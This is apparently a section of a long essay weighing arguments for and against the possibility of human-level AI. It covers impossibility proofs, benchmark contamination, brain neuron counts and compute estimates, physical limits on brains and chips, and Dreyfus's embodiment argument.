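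3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

He disputes the second premise most. He uses "emulation" to mean doing a task the same way as the original, step by step, as opposed to getting the same results by any method. He thinks most AI researchers would be content with the same results. There is also no generic human brain to emulate. Human ability covers a range, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within it.

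The book sets a higher standard than this. It states that "inexact predictions are insufficient" when discussing machines that would replace people at complex tasks, and that self-driving cars need to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Rapaport points out that human drivers don't meet that standard either. A self-driving car should be judged by whether it has fewer serious accidents than people do, even if some of them are of a kind that people never have.

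Acting well in a complex system does not always require predicting it. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees even when the weather is unpredictable, because it measures the temperature and reacts. Answering questions about a contract is far harder, but it does not require predicting what a particular lawyer would say on a given day, which other lawyers cannot predict either.

Rapaport also finds a gap in the fourth premise. The book says that complex systems do not meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model, which leaves open whether someone will invent another type. Landgrebe and Smith nearly make the premise true by definition, since their definition of "complex" includes unpredictability, but then they need to show that the brain's cognitive abilities are complex in that sense. They also cite a textbook by Stefan Thurner and colleagues as an authority on complex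 systems, although it describes such systems as algorithmic and rejects the idea that nobody can understand them.

### Simulating the brain from physics

Another reply to Landgrebe and Smith starts from physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine, operating by finite means, could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. This is the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which the emulation argument uses in a looser form. An ordinary computer cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems, so Deutsch introduced the idea of a universal quantum computer, which can. If the brain is a finite physical system, such a machine could simulate it to any desired precision.

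Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem, and that physics has good models mainly of artificial or highly idealised systems. Their main objection is that using the principle requires already having the brain's equations and starting state. In quantum mechanics, a closed system evolves according to its Hamiltonian, which describes the energies and interactions of all its parts. Nobody knows how to use this to model a brain, because that would require specifying the interactions of roughly 10²⁶ particles, measuring all their states at one moment, and doing the same for the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information.

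They are right about that, so the principle can't serve as a plan for building AI. The point is a weaker objection to brain emulation as Chalmers describes it, which would start from cells and connections and approximate the rest. Intoxication shows that some details of brain chemistry matter, but people keep most of their abilities through tiredness, mild fevers and the gradual loss of neurons, so a copy can presumably get some details wrong. The starting state is also a smaller problem than it looks, because engineers would need to measure it exactly only if they wanted to copy a particular person. Any workable starting state would do for building a mind of human ability.

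Landgrebe and Smith add that even a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single history of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. This is no objection to AI, because that history would be the life of an intelligent person. A machine that coped with the world as well as that person does would have human-level intelligence, whether or not it could make predictions.

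Landgrebe and Smith treat a theorem about neural networks in a similar way. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a network with one layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired, if it has enough units. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem does not show that training will find the right weights. It also assumes a fixed function, and they doubt that human behaviour is one. They conclude, correctly it seems, that the obstacle is not a lack of capacity in the network.

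The limit they propose is therefore a practical one. They call AGI mathematically impossible, but they also write that even if a brain could be simulated in principle, we might never be able to obtain the models in practice. Nobody has derived the limit from mathematics, and a good enough record of machines coping with new situations would count against it.

### What benchmark scores leave open

Landgrebe and Smith argue that tests of reasoning and expert knowledge are too unreliable to provide such a record, although language models score higher on them every year. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real software problems from public projects. A program's solution counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests. Developers of leading models used to report their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked, and the best systems got close to 80%.

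Landgrebe and Smith report that in February 2026 OpenAI announced it would stop publishing results on SWE-bench Verified. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, which strongly suggests contamination, meaning that the answers had been in their training data.

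Contamination raises a model's score, but tests that reject working solutions lower it. The audit therefore gives good reason to distrust the benchmark, but doesn't show that the benchmark overstated every model's ability. The 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a model had trouble with.

Landgrebe and Smith also compare scores on SWE-bench Verified with scores on SWE-bench Pro, a successor built to resist contamination. When SWE-bench Pro appeared in 2025, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith warn that contamination explains only part of the gap, because SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also longer and harder, and that the figures are for models from 2025.

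Other kinds of test have weaknesses too. When researchers hid one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, some commercial models could guess it, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the question before. A review of 55 studies concluded that no existing method detects such contamination reliably in all circumstances. Language models that grade other models' answers tend to prefer longer answers. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see all this as an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

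Faulty tests weaken the evidence that machines have general intelligence, but they are not evidence that machines can't have it. Models still score above zero on tests that resist contamination. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge in a footnote that language models are very effective in software engineering when people review their output carefully.

Their criticism does not affect results for which no answer existed to leak. Fortune (2026), for example, credited AI with a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an open problem in algebra. The audit of SWE-bench also does not affect ARC-AGI-3, which puts systems into unfamiliar puzzle environments. Such evidence bears more directly on Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on sequences of tokens absent from their training data. Taken literally, the prediction has already failed, because almost any thirty-word sentence is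 new and language models routinely handle new sentences. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean new kinds of problem, but they would need to define in advance what counts as a new kind, because otherwise every success will look like something the machine had seen before.

### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues grant much more than Landgrebe and Smith do. They accept, for the sake of argument, that human thinking is a computation, so a program matching it must exist. But they claim to have proved that nobody can find such a program by learning from human behaviour in any realistic amount of time.

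They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes of a situation paired with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors or bias. She may use any method of machine learning, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Her task, which the paper names AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that behaves roughly as people do. "Roughly" sets a very low standard:

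Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in n binary digits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in s. If there are eight possible behaviours and people might show two of them in s, random choice succeeds 25% of the time, and A has to beat 25% by a small margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

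Van Rooij and colleagues argue that this task is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². At a billion steps a second, a problem of size 100 takes a hundred-thousandth of a second if it needs n² steps, and about 40 trillion years if it needs 2ⁿ. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield fast methods for an enormous family of other problems whose answers are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem, though nobody has proved it, and the theorem assumes they are right.

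The proof works by reduction, which means showing that anyone who could solve one problem could use the solution to solve another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem in this case is Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies samples of an n-digit string x paired with a single digit y, along with a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most a given length computes y from x perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to tell which. The cases could hardly be more different, and yet Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is intractable. The reduction goes like this:

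1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method, M, for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each string x as a "situation" and each digit y as the "behaviour" that goes with it.
3. Run M on these samples many times, and test each program it produces on fresh samples.
4. If a perfect program exists, M will almost certainly have found one that clearly beats chance in at least one of the runs. If none exists, no program of the permitted length can clearly beat chance, so M cannot have found one.
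5. The score of the best program therefore tells the two cases apart, and does so quickly.
6. Hirahara proved that nobody can do this quickly, so M does not exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues draw the sweeping conclusion that any AI system engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. They say the same of systems that model a single broad ability, such as language or reasoning. Building a mind piece by piece would not help, they argue, because a fast way to make the pieces and fit them together would also be a fast way to make the whole. They also expect any apparent likeness to people to vanish under rigorous enough testing.

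### Guerzhoy's reply

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) found a gap in the second step of the reduction. Dr. Ingenia's method is supposed to work on human behaviour, but the reduction applies it to any strings and digits that a fast procedure can generate. A method might work very well on human behaviour and fail on those. The proof works only if AI-by-Learning means learning from arbitrary data sources, and in the appendix to their paper van Rooij and colleagues do require the method to work regardless of the distribution. Their proof shows that no fast method learns everything that a short, efficient program could do, and computer scientists have accepted versions of that result since the 1980s.

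To show that something was wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaced human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the pictures, yet a neural network learned to do so in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones, which is trivially easy. It does not depend on human thinking being general, so it would not help van Rooij and colleagues to reply that ImageNet is a narrow task.

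It is a mistake to assume that every problem in a hard family is hard. Guerzhoy draws a comparison with satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together, which is NP-hard in general but easy if each condition mentions only two variables. Modelling human behaviour might be an easy case or a hard one, but human behaviour certainly isn't arbitrary. Chess players nearly always make legal moves, and English speakers mostly follow English grammar.

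According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has treated the theorem's restriction to data that a fast procedure can generate as significant. Guerzhoy answers that the restriction excludes far too little. A cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can recover it from the result, is fast to compute but practically impossible to learn from examples, and nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour contains anything like it. Van Rooij's group does not seem to have published a reply to him. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article on the wider subject announced by Radboud University, van Rooij and Guest still call AI systems decoys and warn psychologists against using them as a short cut.

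To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour precisely enough to prove theorems about it, which nobody knows how to do. They would also have to rule out every inductive bias (a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others) that might suit human behaviour. For example, the network that first did well on ImageNet looked for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, which suits photographs but would be useless for scrambled data.

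Another possibility is to look for some part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as scrambled data. People can follow almost any set of instructions with pen and paper, so their behaviour may include the results of arbitrary programs. Guerzhoy replies that learning this behaviour may become much easier if the training data include the intermediate steps. If somebody deliberately removes those steps, as with a message encrypted with a secret key, then failing to learn the behaviour is unsurprising and has little to do with intelligence.

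Even if the theorem were repaired, it would be more about how closely a program resembles people than about how capable it is. Dr. Ingenia's program succeeds only when it does something a person might do. By that standard, a chess program fails when it makes moves no human would consider, even when those are its best moves. The theorem also describes how difficulty grows as situations get more complicated, not how much computation a situation of everyday complexity would need.

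Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite, and it remains possible that nobody will ever find a learning method that suits human behaviour. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) observes that many doubts about language models come down to this same question of what the models can learn from a feasible amount of data, even when the doubters present their objections as deeper. He also argues against intractability. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that speak, so if producing them is intractable, either the common belief about NP-hard problems is false or something extremely unlikely happened.

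The choice is less stark than that, because evolution had to produce only one such species, while intractability concerns an endless family of problems. Shulman and Bostrom's point about luck also applies here. Evolution also had no human behaviour to copy. It produced brains that learn quickly from little experience, and a machine without anything equivalent might need far more data than people will ever produce.

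## What the brain's size and wiring contribute to ability

Brains differ in weight, number of neurons and layout, and comparing them gives some idea of what ability depends on. If ability depends mainly on how much computing a brain does, machines will need to do a comparable amount or use a more efficient method. If it depends on one particular way of wiring neurons together, a machine wired differently might be less capable than a brain, whatever the machine's size.

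### Brain size and neuron counts

Brain weight alone is a poor guide to intelligence. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* points out that a cow's brain weighs well over 100 times as much as a mouse's, yet cows are no cleverer. Large bodies have more skin to monitor and more muscle to control, so biologists compare an animal's brain mass with the mass expected for its body size. Across mammals, brain mass grows roughly as the ¾ power of body mass, so an animal 16 times as heavy as another should have a brain about 8 times as heavy. The encephalization quotient is the actual brain mass divided by the expected one. Humans score 7.5, bottlenose dolphins 5.3, monkeys up to 4.8 and oxen 0.5. This ranking looks sensible, but the quotient itself is unlikely to be what produces intelligence, since people do not become less intelligent when they gain weight.

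The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons instead. She dissolves brain tissue into a liquid in which the cell nuclei float freely, then counts the nuclei in small samples. She has found that two brains of the same weight can hold very different numbers of neurons. A rodent species with twice the brain mass of another has only about 60% more neurons, because its neurons are bigger. In primates, twice the mass means roughly twice the neurons. A human brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and has about 86 billion neurons, while a rodent brain with that many would weigh roughly 45 kilograms. Herculano-Houzel describes the human brain as an ordinary primate brain scaled up. If she is right, much of what sets people apart from monkeys may come from quantity, which engineers can usually supply.

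Elephants seem at first not to fit. In 2014 Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human number. But about 97% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that people rely on for perception, planning and language, had only 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in a human cortex. (Most human neurons are in the cerebellum too, about 69 billion of the 86 billion.)

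Gerhard Roth, who reviewed the evidence with Ursula Dicke in 2005, told Scientific American that only the number of neurons in the cortex, together with their speed, tracks intelligence closely across species. He measures intelligence roughly, by the complexity of an animal's behaviour. The long-finned pilot whale, at least, may not fit this pattern. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that it has 37 billion neurons in its cortex, about twice the human number. They used a different counting method, and Herculano-Houzel expects whales to have far fewer. If the figure is right, either pilot whales are much more intelligent than people have recognised or intelligence depends on something important that the count leaves out.

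People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests, on average. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies covering more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. In 2019, Gideon Nave and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 using scans of 13,608 British adults from a single project. Brain volume was associated with less than 4% of the variation in scores in that sample (the square of the correlation). At that correlation, someone whose brain is larger than about five-sixths of other people's would be expected to score about three IQ points above average. Men's brains are about a tenth larger than women's, but there is no matching difference in average intelligence.

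Wiring may also matter. In 2009 Edward Bullmore and colleagues found that people with the most direct and fastest communication between brain areas had the best working memory. But they tested only 29 people, and a correlation of 0.3 could easily arise by chance in a sample that small.

Crows and parrots give better evidence about layout. Mammals have a cortex arranged in layers, while the corresponding part of a bird's brain, the pallium, consists largely of clusters of neurons. Yet New Caledonian crows shape twigs into hooks for pulling out insects. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath tested five ravens and reported that the birds would pick out a tool and keep it for a box they could not open until 17 hours later. Johan Lind replied in 2018 that simple learning from rewards could produce the same choices without planning. He based his argument on a computer simulation, so if he is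 right, a machine can also learn to make these choices.

Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found in 2016 that these birds pack their neurons very densely. The figures below combine their counts with Herculano-Houzel's.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.4 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
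| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |

The macaw has slightly more neurons in its pallium than the macaque has in its cortex, though its brain weighs only a quarter as much. This counts against the idea that only a layered cortex can support clever behaviour. It is weaker evidence about machines, because birds and mammals inherited their neurons from a common ancestor. Roth thinks the circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory have the same basic arrangement in honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals. This arrangement may only be the easiest one for evolution to build out of neurons, though a sceptic could take it to be necessary for intelligence.

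### Physical limits on brains and on machines

Wiring is one reason evolution cannot keep adding neurons indefinitely. If each neuron stayed connected to the same fraction of the others, a brain with 100 times as many neurons would need 100 times as many connections per neuron, or 10,000 times as many in total. Large brains avoid this by dividing into specialised areas, with dense wiring inside each area and few long links between them. Even so, wiring takes up a larger share of the volume in larger brains.

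Chips have wiring problems too, but a computer does not need a separate wire for each connection. It can store the connection strengths in memory and send many signals along one cable in turn, but it then needs a lot of memory and has to move data in and out of it quickly. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, mentions that Eugene Izhikevich did not have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synapse strengths in his brain simulation, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith adds that memory and communication often limit AI and brain modelling more than arithmetic speed does.

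Longer wires also delay signals. Signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as to cross a honeybee's. Thicker axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, transmit signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and adds only about 40% to the speed.

Signals travel far faster in machines than in brains, but Takahashi points out that the speed of light still limits how quickly a large machine can respond as a whole. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal to the far side of the Earth would take a tenth of a second, about the same as the brain's response time. Light crosses a data centre one kilometre wide in 5 microseconds, while a nerve signal travelling at 100 metres a second takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a human brain. But a 2-gigahertz processor goes through 10,000 clock ticks in those 5 microseconds,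 so the delay matters more than this comparison suggests. Engineers therefore keep parts that exchange a lot of data close together, much as large brains do.

Evolution can't solve these problems by making everything smaller, because very thin axons produce false signals. Neurons produce their electrical signals with ion channels, proteins that open and close to let charged particles through the cell membrane. Random heat motion sometimes opens a channel. A thick axon has so many channels that this hardly matters, but in an axon 150 to 200 nanometres wide, one such opening can set off a false signal. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin, who worked this out with colleagues, told Scientific American that neurons in the cortex already have axons close to the limit. The thinnest probably produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

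Transistors, the tiny switches on a chip, have a similar problem. Chipmakers add traces of other elements to silicon to control how it conducts, and in a small enough transistor a single extra atom changes how the switch behaves. Manufacturers have responded with new transistor shapes that depend much less on these traces. Evolution can't redesign brains as freely, because every intermediate brain has to keep an animal alive. Machines can also correct errors after they occur. If three copies of a circuit each fail 1% of the time, independently, a majority vote among them fails about 0.03% of the time.

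Brains also need a lot of energy. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of the calories that people burn at rest. Other great apes have 20 to 40 billion neurons, which use about 9% of their calories, and they may have to forage for up to eight hours a day. Herculano-Houzel thinks human ancestors could get enough energy for bigger brains only because they learned to cook, which makes more of the calories in food available. A machine doesn't have to spend time finding food, because its owners can connect it to a power station, though they still have to pay for the electricity and find a grid that can deliver it.

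All of this energy ends up as heat, which the blood has to carry away from the brain. Heat production grows with the volume of tissue and surface area grows more slowly, so a much larger brain would be harder to keep cool. Chips are even harder to cool, since a large AI chip gives off hundreds of watts from a few square centimetres of silicon. Heat is the main reason processor clock speeds have risen so little since the mid-2000s. Engineers now get more computing mostly by running many chips side by side, cooled by pumps and fans. This helps only with work they can divide among the chips.

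Laughlin doubts that even biological brains have a hard limit. He says in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, an earlier version of the same article, that diminishing returns are more likely. Machines may well face them too, but wiring, delay, noise, energy and heat give no reason to expect diminishing returns to begin at human level.

### Estimating the brain's computing rate

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how much computing would be enough to match what a brain does. His preferred method follows signals from neuron to neuron:

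operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

A brain with 100 billion neurons and 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith assumes that each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 signals a second on average, so the whole brain has 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOPs, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

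One FLOP may be enough because a signal mainly raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage, which a program can represent as a single addition. The allowance of 100 covers how this effect builds up and fades, and leaves some room for processes that the simple model omits. The signal rate is low because neurons can fire more than 100 times a second but could not all keep that up. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons fired an average of 1.8 times a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

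A program also has to work out when each neuron fires. In an "integrate-and-fire" model, inputs add up until the voltage crosses a threshold. This takes up to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. The more detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks several kinds of charged particle, needs about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹⁷ for the brain. Either would roughly fit within Carlsmith's range.

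Takahashi's figure of 10¹⁶ calculations a second also falls within that range. He does not derive it, but Ralph Merkle reached the same figure in 1989 by multiplying 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 signals a second. Carlsmith thinks 10 signals a second is probably too many. Agreement among such estimates is weak support for them, because most use the same method and would all be wrong if it left out something important.

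Another method starts from a part of the brain whose job engineers can already do. In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need 10⁹ calculations a second to do the work of the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. This is also within Carlsmith's range, but the retina may be a poor sample of the brain, since signals flow through it almost entirely in one direction and its task is unusually well defined.

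Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He compares this to counting the bricks in a bridge, which shows how many are enough but not whether a bridge could be built with fewer. The estimate also doesn't show how hard it would be to find the right program. Forecasters have nevertheless used such figures to predict when human-level AI will arrive.

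### Where a much higher estimate comes from

In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Dettmers estimated the brain's computation at 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which he called a lower bound. This is about 100,000 times Takahashi's figure and a million times the figure Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. All three estimates use almost the same number of neurons, and most of the gap comes from how much computation Dettmers thinks a single neuron does.

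Neurons receive most of their signals on branches called dendrites. Dendrites pass these signals to the cell body, as in the simplest models, but they can also produce spikes of their own, so inputs arriving close together on a branch strengthen one another. Dettmers therefore compares each neuron to a convolutional network, which repeatedly applies a small grid of weights, called a filter, to different parts of its input. The number of operations is roughly the size of the filter times the size of the input.

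He attributes nearly all of the brain's computing to the cerebellum, and considers its Purkinje cells by far the most important part of the calculation. There are about 100 million of these large neurons, and he assigns each one 100,000 synapses, five time steps of input and a filter of 10 × 1,000 × 5 = 50,000 weights. Counting one operation per synapse would give 10¹³ operations for each round of signals. Applying the filter to all five time steps multiplies this by 250,000. At 200 rounds a second, which is within the range he gives for neurons, the total is 5 × 10²⁰ operations a second, about half of his estimate.

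His emphasis on the cerebellum is hard to reconcile with people who lack one. In 2014, doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had been born without a cerebellum. She had learned to walk and talk late, was unsteady on her feet and slurred her speech, but she had only mild mental impairment. If the cerebellum does nearly all of the brain's computing, then most of that computing is unnecessary for most thinking.

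Dendrites may also take less computation to model than Dettmers supposes. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to the organisation that published Carlsmith's report, suggested an argument based on their branching shape. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes one operation, and each more complicated step takes ten. Adding up all the inputs in the cell body and applying one such step takes 1,010 operations. If the inputs are instead split among ten branches, each with its own complicated step, and the cell body then adds up the results and applies another, the total rises only to 1,120. A branching tree cannot have more of these steps than it has inputs, so the total can rise at most about elevenfold.

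Carlsmith notes that the argument compares two models that both update every input at every time step, whereas his own range counts operations only when a signal arrives. If a program had to recompute every branch each millisecond, even when nothing was happening, dendrites could still raise his figures by a factor of 100 or 1,000. He thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to work out when neurons fire.

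### Imitating a single neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tested how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one neuron. They started with a detailed simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron from the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch. They sent random signals to synapses all over the simulated cell's dendrites and recorded its voltage and spikes. Then they trained networks to predict its response millisecond by millisecond, and tested them on new inputs.

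To check the method, the researchers first imitated a simple integrate-and-fire neuron, for which a network with a single hidden unit was enough. The pyramidal cell was much harder to imitate, and the networks that fitted it well had seven layers with 128 channels each. A network of this size accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. Given one moment when the cell fired and one when it did not, the network assigned a higher chance of a spike to the first about 99% of the time. The version published the following year, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), puts the required depth at five to eight layers.

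Most of the difficulty in imitating the cell came from NMDA receptors, proteins at the synapses that respond to a chemical signal from the sending neuron. The current they let through lasts tens of milliseconds and depends on the local voltage, and therefore on the activity of neighbouring synapses. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer could imitate the cell. Because the complexity can be traced to these receptors, it is unlikely to be an accident of how they trained the networks.

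*In the Spotlight*, published by the researchers' own institute, ELSC, equates one such neuron to about 600 to 900 simple artificial ones (seven layers of 128 make 896). Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network needs about 10 million multiply-add pairs per millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 100 billion neurons, that is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, twice Dettmers's figure.

But the experiment found a network that is large enough, and a smaller one might do. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports that the seven-layer network has 9.2 million adjustable parameters and that four layers perform almost as well. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a model with built-in memory units that let past inputs fade at different rates. A version with 8,104 parameters accurately predicts the same simulated cell. If each parameter takes part in one multiplication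 and one addition per millisecond, using this model of the same neuron lowers the figure for the whole brain by a factor of roughly 1,000, to about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

The required size also depends on what the network has to predict. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes earlier work by Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel, who needed only two layers to predict a simulated neuron's average firing rate. Beniaguev and colleagues wanted to predict the timing of every spike to within a millisecond. Neuroscientists disagree about how often such precision matters to the brain, and Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many but not all cases.

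The experiment also does not show that a neuron can do everything a seven-layer network can. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but the hurricane cannot do the supercomputer's other work. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest testing whether a living pyramidal cell can be taught a task that such a network can learn, like recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that simple models of neurons miss a great deal. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Carlsmith interviewed, is very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

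A network of many simple neurons might be as capable as one with a few complicated neurons. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) studies this trade-off by connecting about a thousand artificial neurons with internal memory into a single trainable network. These neurons resemble real ones more closely than the units in most current AI systems do, but they are still far simpler than living cells.

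### Power and cost

Physics gives a reason to doubt that the brain itself does anything like 10²¹ arithmetic operations a second. Erasing a bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. (Carlsmith cites a ceiling of about 2 × 10²² from Anders Sandberg, who used a lower energy per bit.) If an arithmetic operation erases at least ten bits, as Takahashi assumes for ordinary computing, the ceiling drops to about 7 × 10²⁰ operations a second, slightly below Dettmers's figure. Neurons also use far more than the minimum energy, at least 100,000 times as much according to a 1998 estimate by Laughlin and colleagues. A digital imitation of the brain might still need 10²¹ operations a second, but most of them would then be overhead from imitating living tissue on a computer.

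Present-day computers use far more power than brains do. A brain runs on 20 watts, while the largest AI data centres of 2026 draw around a gigawatt, enough for 50 million brains. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years, and a one-gigawatt data centre uses that much in 13 seconds.

But a data centre serves many users at once, so a single chip is a fairer comparison. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 700 watts. If Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ is enough, one H100 matches a brain's computing rate at 35 times the power. On Dettmers's figure, matching one brain would take about a million H100s, which would need about 1.5 gigawatts if networking, cooling and other equipment double the power.

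This difference limits what people can afford to run, but not how well a machine can perform if somebody pays for the power. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity for one H100 and its share of the other equipment costs about 14 cents an hour, less than almost any wage. For a million chips it would cost about $150,000 an hour, not counting the chips themselves. That would make replacing ordinary workers impractical, but a few problems would be valuable enough to justify the expense. The limit would last only until someone found a cheaper method than imitating the brain neuron by neuron.

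These are the amounts of computing needed to run a system, and training it takes much more. Carlsmith gives the example of a network that needed about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. Developers can train a network once and copy it, whereas each human brain has to do its own learning.

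## Abilities that may depend on a body or on consciousness

Estimates of the brain's computing rate don't account for a living body or conscious experience. Some philosophers and scientists think people may need one or both to do what they do. If so, a computer as fast as a brain could still lack some human abilities.

### Dreyfus on skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued for decades that skilled people do not follow rules. *Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus, 2002) describes how an adult learns to drive. A novice changes gear when the speedometer reaches a set number, and a slightly better driver listens to the engine. An expert slows down for a bend without calculating anything and usually without noticing. Dreyfus calls this skilled coping. He takes the idea that the body tends towards a "maximal grip" on its situation from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty.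 For example, visitors to a gallery move to where they can see a painting best, without choosing the distance in advance.

In *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment*, Dreyfus adds evidence from aviation. Instructor pilots taught beginners to scan the instruments in a fixed order and believed that they followed it themselves. When Air Force psychologists recorded the instructors' eye movements in simulated flight, they found no fixed order.

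This is a good argument against programs built from explicit rules, since experts cannot write down rules they do not use. It doesn't work against neural networks, which learn from examples, and Dreyfus welcomed them as a better model of skill. His case against networks is about how they generalise:

1. To learn human skills, a network has to treat situations as similar when people do.
2. Any two situations are similar in countless ways, so examples alone do not show which similarities matter.
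3. People agree on what matters because they have similar brains, because their bodies lead them to meet things in a similar order, and because similar outcomes satisfy them.
4. A network without a body lacks these influences.
5. So it is very unlikely to learn to cope in the human world.

A child constantly comes across objects within reach and learns how to grip them, so it becomes obvious to sort objects by whether they are small enough to pick up. A network trained on pictures might sort them by colour instead.

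Dreyfus's conclusion applies only to machines without bodies. He writes that networks will not acquire human skills until someone puts them into robots with bodies like ours, which engineers could in theory do. For the argument to apply to all machines, it would need a further premise that only a living body would be enough. He also concedes that a being without a body could master chess by playing on an imagined board.

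The fourth premise is also doubtful, because networks can pick up these influences indirectly. Today's networks learn from text and photographs made by people with bodies. A language model has never lifted a cup, but its training text contains many sentences about people lifting, filling and dropping cups. Learning from such descriptions may be enough for some skills.

### Mitchell on the brain and the body

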